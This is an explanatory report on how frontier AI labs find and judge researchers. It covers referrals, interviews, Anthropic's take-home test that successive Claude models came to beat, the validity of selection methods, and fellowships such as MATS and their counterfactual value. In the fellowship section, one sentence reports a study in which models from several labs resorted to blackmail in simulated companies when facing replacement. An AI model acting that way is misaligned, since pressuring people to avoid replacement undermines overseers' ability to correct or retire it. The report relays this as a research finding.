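People who finished a doctorate in 2024 probably started in 2018 or 2019 and learned from the professors who were there at the time, so the number of 2024 graduates is a poor guide to the effect of the 2026 departures. If those departures reduce the number of graduates, the effect will appear mainly in the early 2030s, when it will be hard to separate from the effect of the 2025 drop in doctoral intake. A shortage of funded places currently seems to limit numbers more than a lack of professors does. The departures may do more harm to what students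 learn, especially about the largest models, than to how many graduate.

### Should universities pay for stars?

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, an essay in Nature, that it would be a mistake for a rich university to try to outbid the labs for a few famous people. They think the companies' largest offers, such as a reported $250 million over four years from Meta, rest on the old software legend of the "10x engineer", who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They cite research on papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that larger collaborations had more impact even after allowing for self-citation. They also cite a study showing that Nobel laureates' teams have grown. They conclude that money does more good when it builds strong institutions, such as the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves.

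The evidence about teams doesn't quite support the conclusion about pay. A large team may succeed because one member chooses the right problem, and a company could be paying for that person's judgment. Google DeepMind, which Sanders and Schneier praise for its work on protein structures, is one of the companies hiring professors.

Their advice to universities holds up better than their criticism of the companies. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a version of the essay that Schneier posted, recommends raising pay for graduate students and postdocs and limiting its growth for high-profile professors. It also recommends giving academics credit towards promotion for advising governments or maintaining open-source software. Finally, it recommends that universities put more emphasis on intellectual freedom, since companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20% less than companies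 that don't.

Being willing to accept 20% less than industry pay wouldn't keep many stars in academia, because 80% of $1.94 million is still about $1.55 million, four times what the best-paid academics earn. It matters much more for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men in AI averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, so accepting 20% less than the industry salary would close about half the gap. For women, who averaged $113,000 and $77,000, it would close more than 60%. A university therefore has a reasonable chance of competing if it spends its money on junior staff, but holding down senior pay risks driving away more of the people who supervise them.

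None of this gives professors more computing power, and Akcigit and colleagues suggest that publicly funded computing may matter as much as ordinary research subsidies. Switzerland has tried something similar on a modest scale. Two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model whose code, data and training process are all open. It isn't meant to compete with the frontier labs, but students who work on such a project can learn how to train a large model without leaving the university, and they can publish everything they find.

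## How do companies find and judge candidates?

A company that wants to hire a professor can read years of their papers and ask colleagues about their work. But most applicants have published little or nothing, and nobody at the company knows them. The company has to predict how well they will do research over several years from a short résumé and a few hours of contact. If one of its employees has already worked with an applicant, it can learn much more with almost no effort.

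### Referrals and acquaintances

A former colleague knows who among a paper's eight authors had the idea, who rescued the experiments and who did almost nothing, which the paper itself doesn't show. The colleague also has some reason to be honest, because an employee who recommends a weak candidate loses credibility with the hiring manager. A friend at the company can also tell candidates what the work is like before they accept.

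The labs give referred candidates a head start. *How to get (and ace) interviews at OpenAI!* (Sale, 2025) reports that OpenAI's recruiting team reviews the résumé of anyone an employee refers, whereas at companies such as Microsoft many referrals go unread unless they come from the hiring manager. Sale, whose firm helps candidates negotiate job offers, also noticed that OpenAI used to favour people from Google Brain and DeepMind, which Google later merged. *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide that an interview-preparation company wrote after talking to Anthropic's engineers, says a referred engineer may be able to skip the coding challenge. Google DeepMind employees can refer former colleagues, fellow alumni or friends whose work they can vouch for, but not strangers who contact them online.

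The labs' hiring pages don't give the share of recruits who came through referrals, or how many had worked or published with someone on the team. Some hiring managers think having worked with a person is the best way to judge them, and studies of other industries partially support this. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists lower turnover and lower recruiting costs among the likely benefits of referrals, but is less sure about productivity. In 2015, Stephen Burks, Hoffman and two colleagues examined personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, call centres and technology. Referred applicants had similar skills to the others, but were more likely to get an offer and accept it, and quit less often once hired. They were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred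 technology workers produced more patents, the measure closest to research.

Paying employees more for referrals doesn't necessarily bring in better people. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in a grocery chain, where bigger bonuses produced more referrals but weaker ones. Having a referral programme at all cut attrition by 15%, mostly because workers who had joined without a referral also stayed longer in stores with a programme. The researchers' best explanation is that employees like having a say in hiring. Grocery stores are very different from research labs, but the trial shows that the benefits of a referral programme may not all come from the people referred.

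Employees can refer only people they know. If most of a lab's researchers come from a dozen universities and a few rival companies, most of its referrals will too, and the people hired this way will refer others from the same places. An equally able researcher in Lagos, or in the statistics department of an insurance firm, won't be referred if no one at the lab knows them. The lab can therefore miss most of the good candidates even if every employee recommends honestly.

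For someone in that position, an acquaintance may be more useful than a close friend. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that weak ties, people we know slightly, are especially good for finding work. Close friends tend to know one another and hear the same news, while an acquaintance has a different social circle. Granovetter interviewed professional and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found the job through a contact, 17% saw that contact at least twice a week, 56% saw them less often but more than once a year, and 28% saw them once a year or less. Most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so these figures don't show that a given acquaintance helps more than a given friend.

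To find that out, researchers needed to change people's networks at random. LinkedIn, a professional networking site, had done so in effect while testing its "People You May Know" feature, which suggests new contacts. Some members saw more suggestions of people close to their existing network, and others saw more distant ones. *Weak ties, failed tries, and success* (2022), a commentary in Science, describes how this gave researchers a causal test of Granovetter's idea with tens of millions of people. Karthik Rajkumar, a social scientist at LinkedIn, and four colleagues analysed tests from 2015 and 2019, during which members formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs. They measured the strength of a tie between two members as

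strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of contacts the two share, and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of contacts each of them has. This is the share of all their contacts, leaving out the pair themselves, whom both of them know. If each has 100 contacts and they share 10, the strength is 10/188, or about 5%.

The researchers then looked for cases in which, at least a year after two members connected, one joined a company where the other had already worked. In the raw correlations, strong ties seemed to help more. But when the researchers used only the random differences between members, more shared contacts made a job more likely up to about ten, and less likely after that. Ties between people who hardly ever messaged each other helped the most. Sinan Aral, one of the five, told MIT News that this contradicts the "paradox of weak ties", the earlier finding that close contacts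 are more useful. In industries that rely heavily on software, weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ones, though the researchers could not count jobs for that comparison.

The experiment doesn't show whether the contact mentioned an opening, recommended the candidate or did nothing. The difference matters at a lab with rules like Google DeepMind's, because a slight acquaintance can tell someone about a job but can't vouch for their work. A former colleague can vouch for it, but probably knows mostly the same people as the candidate. So an outsider who hears about a job through a weak tie usually still has to apply like everyone else.

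### From application to offer

Some candidates never apply, because the lab approaches them first. Sarah Warkov works at OpenAI as a sourcer, a recruiter who finds promising people and persuades them to interview. In OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), she described tracking who is joining which company and who is working on good ideas, and searching the results of Rubik's Cube competitions. Anthropic uses its model, Claude, to help identify people to approach, but doesn't let it make hiring decisions, according to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025).

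Everyone else starts with a form and a résumé. Warkov, who hires for robotics, reviews more than 1,000 applicants a month, or about 50 every working day. Even if Warkov spent half of each day on this, each applicant would get about five minutes. Warkov looks for people who have built something from start to finish. He or she also wants to see results in numbers, such as how much money a project saved, and gives much less weight to a long list of technologies.

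OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the next steps there. If the résumé looks promising, a recruiter or hiring manager calls to discuss the applicant's experience and goals. The applicant then completes at least one skills assessment, which may be a take-home project, a technical test or a coding session with an interviewer, depending on the team. Those who pass spend four to six hours with four to six interviewers over one or two days, usually by video. The company aims to decide within a week and may ask for references at that point, so references serve as a final check rather than a way to get an interview.

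Anthropic's process for software engineers is similar. The interview-preparation guide describes a 30-minute call, a coding challenge of 60 to 90 minutes and a final round of four to five hours, after which the company matches successful candidates to teams. Candidates may look things up while they code. Anthropic advises anyone with an engineering background to apply as an engineer, even if they hope to do research, saying they will do better in the interviews and have just as much influence on the company's direction.

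Google DeepMind's hiring process takes four to ten weeks, and its interviewers assess every candidate against defined criteria. A researcher who went through an earlier version told the company that the process began with questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning, then moved on to coding, and gave roughly equal weight to coding and research skills.

None of the three companies lists a work trial, in which a candidate does the job for days or weeks before the employer decides whether to hire them. A trial is difficult for anyone who already has a job, and the company would have to show confidential work to an outsider. Residencies and fellowships let a company observe fewer people for much longer.

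Anthropic doesn't give feedback on résumés or interviews, so rejected applicants learn little from applying. It asks them to wait 12 months before reapplying unless their skills or experience have changed materially.

### Tests that AI can pass

Take-home tests used to be the part of this process that most resembled the job. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume explains how Anthropic's own models spoiled one such test. Hume helps lead the company's performance engineers, who make its models run faster on the available chips. In November 2023 the company was adding far more chips than it had engineers to work on. Hume asked people on Twitter to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than staff had time to interview. Hume then spent two weeks designing the test.

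Candidates got a simulated chip, a program that ran slowly on it and four hours to speed the program up. Their score was the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) the program needed. They could reduce it by dividing the work between processors, applying one instruction to many numbers at once, or packing several instructions into one step. The problem required no knowledge of machine learning and was deep enough that even strong candidates didn't finish. Hume allowed AI tools because engineers use them at work.

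About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. The top scorer from the Twitter group soon worked around a compiler bug that was delaying a launch. Several of the team's best performers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little experience on their résumés. This is good evidence that the test identified people a résumé screen would have missed. However, nobody knows how well the candidates Anthropic turned down would have done in the job.

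By May 2025 more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had handed the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That worked for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour, but stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory couldn't supply data any faster. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found a way round the problem and matched the best human score within the two hours.

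Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI, but a ban would have been hard to enforce and would have made the test less like the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is well ahead, so a candidate's best strategy might be to just watch Claude work. Hume instead tried a harder problem, taken from a tricky piece of work at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved that too when it had longer to think. Engineers have struggled with similar problems on many kinds of chip, so the model had plenty of examples to draw on.

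Opus 4.5 finally failed on a set of puzzles that no engineer would meet at work. Candidates write programs in a tiny, awkward instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. In early results, scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work. But Hume regretted losing the original test's resemblance to the job, and concluded that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the puzzles may not have lasted long either.

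Anthropic also published the original problem as an open challenge with no time limit. Anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result by its launch, could send in their code with a résumé. The best human result within two hours was about 1,790. With better supporting software and many hours to work, Opus 4.5 later reached 1,363, but the best human solution was still substantially faster when Hume wrote. People therefore kept an advantage on long tasks, which are the hardest to fit into a hiring process.

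Other companies have changed their interviews, either to prevent candidates from using AI or to allow it. According to Shibu (2025), in *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*, Google began requiring at least one in-person interview, while recruiters complained of candidates reading out answers from AI tools. In a survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, 58% of interviewers at big technology companies said they had changed their questions to counter such cheating. Some at Meta had switched to more open-ended questions. Meta has also added a stage in which candidates use AI on a full codebase, according to LeadDev. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* reports that Google has begun to allow AI in some interviews.

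Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tell candidates not to use AI in live interviews or set tasks unless they have permission. This rule makes it clear whose work the interviewer is looking at, but candidates have to work without tools they would use all day on the job. Hume's engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems and working out how to check that they are correct. These skills are hard to test objectively in a couple of hours, with or without AI.

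### How well do interviews and tests predict performance?

Psychologists measure the quality of a selection method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A validity of zero means the scores don't predict performance, and one means they predict it perfectly. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the standard validity estimates from 1998 with their own. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers against fixed criteria. A work sample is a test that copies part of the job.

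| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Nine in ten settings are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Most of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had overcorrected for a real problem, which is that a company sees only how the people it hires perform. If it chose them by their test scores, those scores will all be fairly high, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker among them than among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjusted their figures upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the company had nearly always chosen in other ways. Their scores varied almost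 as much as applicants' scores would, so the figures from those studies needed little adjustment.

On these figures, a lab would gain more from structuring its interviews than from asking for years of experience. OpenAI's promise of a consistent process and Google DeepMind's defined criteria are steps toward structured interviews, though a free-ranging talk with a senior scientist may be closer to an unstructured one. The choice of method also affects who gets hired. White test-takers scored higher than Black test-takers on average, by about 0.7 standard deviations on work samples and about 0.2 in structured interviews.

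These averages come from many kinds of work, and validity varies a lot between settings. A frontier lab may also care less about typical performance than about finding the few people who will have an important idea. The lab can't tell whether its process does better or worse than the average unless it keeps records of interview scores and later results.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a lab for 20 posts, so it accepts 2%. It gives everyone a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 and hires the 20 with the highest scores. Suppose also that ability and scores both follow a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each applicant's score is

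score = 0.42 × ability + 0.91 × luck

Luck here means everything in the score unrelated to ability, such as a question that happens to suit the candidate or a bad night's sleep. The 0.91 is √(1 − 0.42²), which gives the scores the same spread as ability.

The 20 best applicants average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability. A typical one can expect a score of 0.42 × 2.4, or about 1.0, but needs about 2.05 to be hired. Luck has to make up the difference, and it must be at least (2.05 − 1.0) / 0.91, or 1.15 standard deviations above average. About one person in eight is that lucky, so the lab hires about 3 of its 20 best applicants.

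The same calculation works for other methods. Sackett and colleagues found that combinations of five common methods had an average validity of 0.47.

| How the lab chooses its 20 hires | Validity | Hires from the best 20 | Hires from the best 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Typical combination of methods | 0.47 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
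| Perfect test | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The lab has little reason to be unhappy with its structured interview. It hires six times as many of the best 20 applicants as it would by lottery, and its average hire is one standard deviation better than its average applicant. Rejections mainly hurt the applicants and anyone who would have benefited from their work. Better tests would fix only part of this, because the lab has only 20 posts and would have to reject 80 of the best 100 applicants even with a perfect test. The rejection of many able people therefore isn't proof that its interviews are bad.

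The numbers depend on the assumptions. Many real applicants are plainly unsuitable, and a screener can remove them quickly. But the 2% is realistic, given that Anthropic hired "dozens" of the roughly 1,000 people who took Hume's test.

Able people can improve their chances by applying to several labs. If five labs each interviewed these 1,000 people and made their mistakes independently, about half of the best 20 would make at least one lab's list. If all five used the same test result, the same 17 of those 20 would miss every list. Separate hiring helps less than this in practice, because labs that recruit from the same conferences and networks tend to overlook the same people.

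Rejected candidates can also succeed by applying to the same lab again. One researcher at Google DeepMind applied for an internship there in 2016 and didn't get an offer, but had met many good researchers during the interviews and decided to try again. The second application succeeded and led to a full-time job. With odds like those in the example, someone who doesn't reapply because they take the first rejection as a judgment of their ability is usually making a mistake.

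### Getting noticed through public work

Newcomers can also do research in public, which gives employers far more to judge than an interview does. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, and challenged people to train it as efficiently as possible. Keller Jordan and others responded with Muon, an optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Muon replaces Adam, the dominant optimizer for about ten years, in the network's inner layers. Jordan now works at OpenAI, according to Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Muon may not be why OpenAI hired him, but any employer could run the code and see how well it worked without knowing or trusting anyone who had worked with its creators.

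Most of the other cases are anecdotes. At the 2025 recruiting event, Natalie Cone, who runs OpenAI's forum, recalled a researcher who had no conventional AI training and became a star. Cone thought the company had found the researcher on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When Cone asked the recruiter Red Avila who it was, Avila said the description fitted a few people.

In 2026 OpenAI looked for researchers through an open competition, Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April under OpenAI's official terms. Entrants had to build the best language model they could in 16 megabytes, including the training code, with no more than ten minutes of training on eight powerful Nvidia chips. OpenAI offered $1 million in computing credits and planned to hire a small group of junior researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*. DePue,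 one of the OpenAI staff behind the contest, said in Inc.'s *What leaders can learn from OpenAI's hiring challenge* that the company had no idea what the best solution might be and wanted to see who would try strange and interesting things, which a test with a known answer can't show.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people entered the contest and sent in over 2,000 entries, and that the company was pleased with the talent it discovered. Many entrants used AI coding agents, which made experiments easier to run and helped more people take part, but also made it harder for OpenAI to tell who deserved credit for what. The contest therefore had some of the same problems as Hume's test, though an entrant who has spent weeks on a problem can at least explain in an interview why one idea worked and another didn't.

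Contests and open-source projects give people without a famous university or employer a better chance than a résumé screen does, but they take a lot of unpaid time. Free computing credits help people who can't afford chips, but they don't free up time for someone with a full-time job and small children. With over 1,000 entrants competing for a few junior posts, most will have to find another route into the field.

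Most public work also has no organiser waiting to read it, so a good blog post by an unknown author may go unnoticed until somebody with contacts at a lab passes it on. Even an acquaintance who has never worked with the author, and so couldn't properly refer them, can send a recruiter the link.

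## What do residencies and fellowships add?

In a residency or fellowship, a lab pays people to do research for several months and sees how they choose experiments and what they do when one fails, which a day of interviews can't show. Participants get a mentor, access to expensive computing and a finished project to show other employers. Programmes like this now train perhaps two thousand people a year for safety research, but nobody has measured how many would have entered the field anyway.

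### From Google Brain to today's programmes

Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, launched a 12-month residency in October 2015, and the first residents arrived the following June (Google, 2017). *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) reports more than 30 papers from that first class at leading venues, with 18 more under review. Many of the residents stayed at Google Brain full-time, and others began doctorates. One resident, Melody Guan, had planned a doctorate in statistics, but the residency led her to choose computer science at Stanford.

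*Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) reports that the programme grew from 27 people in 2016 to nearly 100 in nine locations by 2019. Meta ran a residency for people who wanted more preparation before graduate school, so it supplied doctoral programmes as well as the company. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* is narrower and now offers university students paid internships of 12 to 24 weeks.

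OpenAI started with two mentoring programmes, Scholars and Fellows, and replaced them with a residency in 2022. It said then that over three years the two programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires, who made up one in six of its technical staff. Residents work on a research team's live projects instead of following a curriculum. For the residency, OpenAI wants people from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and avoids doctoral students in machine learning and staff of other labs, according to *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025). The residents it hires are therefore more likely to be new to AI research than the people it hires from rivals.

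OpenAI was taking about 30 residents a year in 2025, which is few for a company that later had 749 open posts. Nearly all who performed well got a job offer, and everyone who got one had accepted, but we can't tell what share of residents were hired without knowing how many performed well. The advertisement for the 2026 residency, which Opportunity Desk (2025) reprinted, says more cautiously that "some" residents may be considered for full-time jobs, depending on their performance and on business needs.

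Fellows, unlike residents, usually aren't employees. Anthropic's fellowship began in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Anthropic says more than 200 people have now taken part. Its researchers pitch projects, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with a mentor. The company doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, whose first fellows started in September.

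MATS, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, runs one of the best-known mentoring programmes for safety research. It started in the winter of 2021–22 and now runs three cohorts a year. Each fellow works with a mentor, who may come from a frontier lab or a small nonprofit, and a research manager, who helps keep the project on track.

The terms of the current programmes differ a good deal.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | What follows |
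|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | $18,300 a month | Works inside a research team | Possible job at OpenAI |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Stipend, stated in the job advertisement | About $15,000 a month | No promised job, though many join Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | Credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to internal systems | First cohort finishes in February 2027 |
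| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects | Possible extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month |

MATS says that more than 80% of its fellows who apply for an extension get one. In August 2026 it launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own research agendas, because some problems need years of work.

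Fellows also produce research, whether or not anyone hires them. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several labs resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another fellow developed a method that needs only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and Anthropic built it into its safeguards. Researchers who join large companies tend to publish less, so a programme that ends with a public paper gives outsiders research they might not otherwise see.

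### How MATS chooses its fellows

According to MATS, its applicants first fill in a form, give some written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on models then take one or two tests of research taste and coding. Applicants who get through these stages apply to particular mentors, who may interview them or set more work. Finally, mentors and applicants rank each other, and a matching process turns the rankings into offers.

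MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records, gives the numbers for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

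Language models did much of the early sorting. One removed applicants who clearly fell below the minimum standard, and others graded the rest. For experimental work, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Humans made the final choice, and mentors declined to rank about three-quarters of the applicants who reached them. The mentors may have judged these applicants too weak, or may have had time to supervise only one or two fellows.

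Information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, according to a summary of the same analysis by MATS (2026). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.6, roughly in line with the better hiring methods. Scores on a commercial coding test helped predict who was admitted but were unrelated to mentors' later ratings, and MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. But mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so, as in the older hiring studies, the test may predict performance among all applicants better than these ratings suggest.

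### How many fellows are there?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of about three years of posts and documents, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety research fellowships this year. It also reports that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which would make them harder to get into than the most selective American universities.

Both figures are rough. The acceptance rates come from the reviewer's own unpublished research. The review doesn't list the programmes behind the total or say whether it includes the estimated few hundred people who complete policy fellowships. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, or about 360 a year, so most of the 2,000 must come from other programmes, some of them short or remote. The total may also count people twice if they do two fellowships in a year.

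The comparison with universities is misleading because applying to a fellowship can take very little effort. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 form as taking one or two hours, which attracts people with little chance of getting in. Serious candidates spend far longer. One applicant recorded spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors, and didn't get a place (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*).

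An acceptance rate also understates a persistent person's chances. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

Many fellowships reject nearly all applicants yet leave places empty. This is partly because juniors need supervision and senior mentors are scarce. Poor selection may also contribute. According to the review, staff who face thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, so they probably miss some good people.

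### Where do the fellows go?

Over 40% of the first cohort of Anthropic fellows joined the company, according to its earlier announcements. If that cohort was as large as planned, that was about five to seven people. The company's current figure, which covers all past cohorts, is over 35%. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, that would be 70 people, though the real number may be smaller because the latest fellows haven't finished. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact count.

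MATS used to say that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. It now says 75%, for those who graduated before 2026. Recent graduates have had less time to find work, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the programme got worse. MATS gives no sample size or response rate for either figure.

The last survey for which MATS published both, in 2024, reached alumni of the first four programmes, and 72 of them replied, a response rate of 46%. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with making models do what people intend. Only 49% of respondents had a job or an internship in the field, and the other 29% were working independently, some of them presumably on short grants.

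The missing replies could change the result a lot. A 46% response rate means there were about 157 alumni, of whom 85 didn't reply. Of the 72 who did, 56 (78%) worked on alignment. If none of the others did, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely, and the later figures of 75% to 80% suggest that the survey wasn't far off. MATS said at the time that it was separately tracing where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. If the later figures rest on that work, they would avoid the problem of missing replies.

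MATS reports that in a 2025 survey of its alumni with 123 respondents, 32 credited the program with better skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were overrepresented among the respondents. Better skills add to the supply of able researchers, whereas a stronger résumé may only help one able applicant get a job ahead of another, although it improves matching if employers would otherwise have overlooked the better applicant.

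### What would have happened without the programme?

A programme's placement rate is the share of its fellows who later work in the field. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between that share and the share of the same people who would have done so without taking part. Selective programmes are likely to have high placement rates even if they have no effect, because they pick people who are already able and keen.

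Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people, and imagine that we could see their careers two years later both with and without it.

| Number of fellows | With the fellowship | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | In safety research | In safety research |
| 25 | In safety research | Doing something else |
| 5 | Doing something else | In safety research |
| 20 | Doing something else | Doing something else |

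The placement rate is 75%, but 55 of these 100 people would have been in safety research without the fellowship, so it added 20 researchers. The five people whom the fellowship put off are hypothetical, but one real MATS alumnus said the experience left them feeling that they didn't have a place in the safety community.

The difference matters to funders. At the summer 2027 rates, MATS will spend $19,200 on each fellow's stipend and $24,000 on computing, or $4.32 million for 100 fellows, not counting housing and staff. That is $57,600 for each fellow who ends up in the field, but $216,000 for each one who would not have entered it without the programme.

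Even 20 may be an overestimate. If ten of the new researchers took posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, and those candidates then left the field, the field gained only ten people. But the 50 who would have become researchers anyway may have started sooner. If each started six months sooner, that adds up to 25 years of research, which the placement rate doesn't count.

A second fellowship recruits physicists and programmers who have never considered safety research. Of its 100 fellows, 40 end up in the field, but 10 would have done so anyway, so the fellowship adds 30 researchers. A donor who compared placement rates would fund the first programme instead.

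Asking alumni what they would have done without a programme gives only limited evidence of what it added. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their published research "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" is a weak claim, and people who enjoyed a programme tend to give it credit. Some alumni were more specific, including one machine-learning engineer who thought that staying in their old job would probably have made them a better engineer.

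### How could someone measure the effect?

The best available way to measure what a programme adds is to compare the careers of many applicants who ranked just above and just below its cut-off. If a programme has 40 places, the applicants ranked 40th and 41st are probably very similar, but only the 40th gets an offer. Economists call this method regression discontinuity and have used it to study university admissions.

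Some people who get an offer turn it down, and others come off the waiting list. The comparison has to allow for this:

effect = (share in the field above the cut-off − share below) / (share who attended above − share below)

Suppose 70% of applicants just above the cut-off later work in safety research, compared with 55% of those just below it. If 90% of the first group and 15% of the second attended, the effect of attending is the 15-point difference in outcomes divided by the 75-point difference in attendance (0.15/0.75), or 20 percentage points.

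The score that MATS applicants need to reach the mentors is the wrong cut-off to use, because mentors almost never rank applicants who only just pass it, so people on both sides of it mostly end up without a place. The waiting list is more promising. In summer 2026 it held 63 people whom at least one mentor had ranked, and the researchers could compare them with the lowest-ranked people who got offers from the same mentors.

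One cohort would be too small. With 40 people on each side and the shares above, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points, so even an estimated effect of 20 points could be due to chance. Pooling a year's three cohorts would bring the standard error down to about 8 points. Somebody would also have to find out what the rejected applicants did next, preferably from public career profiles, because they have little reason to answer a survey.

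Many applicants who miss out on MATS go to another fellowship. If those programmes were just as good, the comparison would show no effect for MATS, even if fellowships as a whole brought hundreds of people into the field. It also would not measure the effect on the strongest fellows, who were never close to the cut-off. Giving the last few places by lottery among equally ranked applicants would make the two groups more alike, but would not solve either of these problems.

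### Fellows who join frontier labs

Some people object that these programmes supply researchers to companies that are also making AI more powerful. Over a third of Anthropic's fellows later join the company, and MATS has mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a company hires a MATS fellow, donors have paid for part of the fellow's training, and the company's staff may have watched the fellow's work for months.

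Few alumni say they work on capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents did, as did two more alumni who replied later. But people on the labs' safety teams generally counted themselves as working on alignment, so the low count won't satisfy critics who think safety work at a lab also speeds up AI, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell and the profits pay for the next one. People can also change teams after they join.

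Defenders reply that safety research is a much smaller field, so the same number of people makes a much bigger difference to it. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a programme sends 90 people into safety and ten into capabilities. Safety research grows by 9% and capabilities research by 0.1%. On these numbers the programme looks good even if several times as many fellows end up working on capabilities.

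This argument depends on which group a lab's safety researchers belong in. Someone who thinks most of their work helps the company build stronger models sooner would move many of the 90 to the other group, while someone who thinks the labs will build those models anyway, and that safety staff make the models less dangerous, would leave the 90 where they are. Alumni surveys can't settle that disagreement, but MATS could narrow it by publishing how many alumni work at each lab and on which kind of team.

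The objection also depends on what fellows would have done without the programme. A machine-learning engineer who joins a lab's safety team after a fellowship might otherwise have joined its capabilities team, in which case the programme did some good by the critics' own standard. But one MATS alumnus said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all without the programme, and weren't sure the change was for the better.

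Programmes can make it easier for fellows to stay outside the labs by funding them for longer, as MATS does with its extensions. But an extension pays less than half as much as OpenAI's residency, and a permanent job at a lab usually pays even more.

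## What happens when companies hire from one another?

Once a researcher has done well at one lab, other labs try to hire them away. This is quicker for the new employer than running a fellowship, because a rival has already paid for the training and seen what the person can do. These moves get more press coverage than any other kind of hiring, though much of the reporting on pay relies on unnamed sources.

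### How a lab hires from a rival

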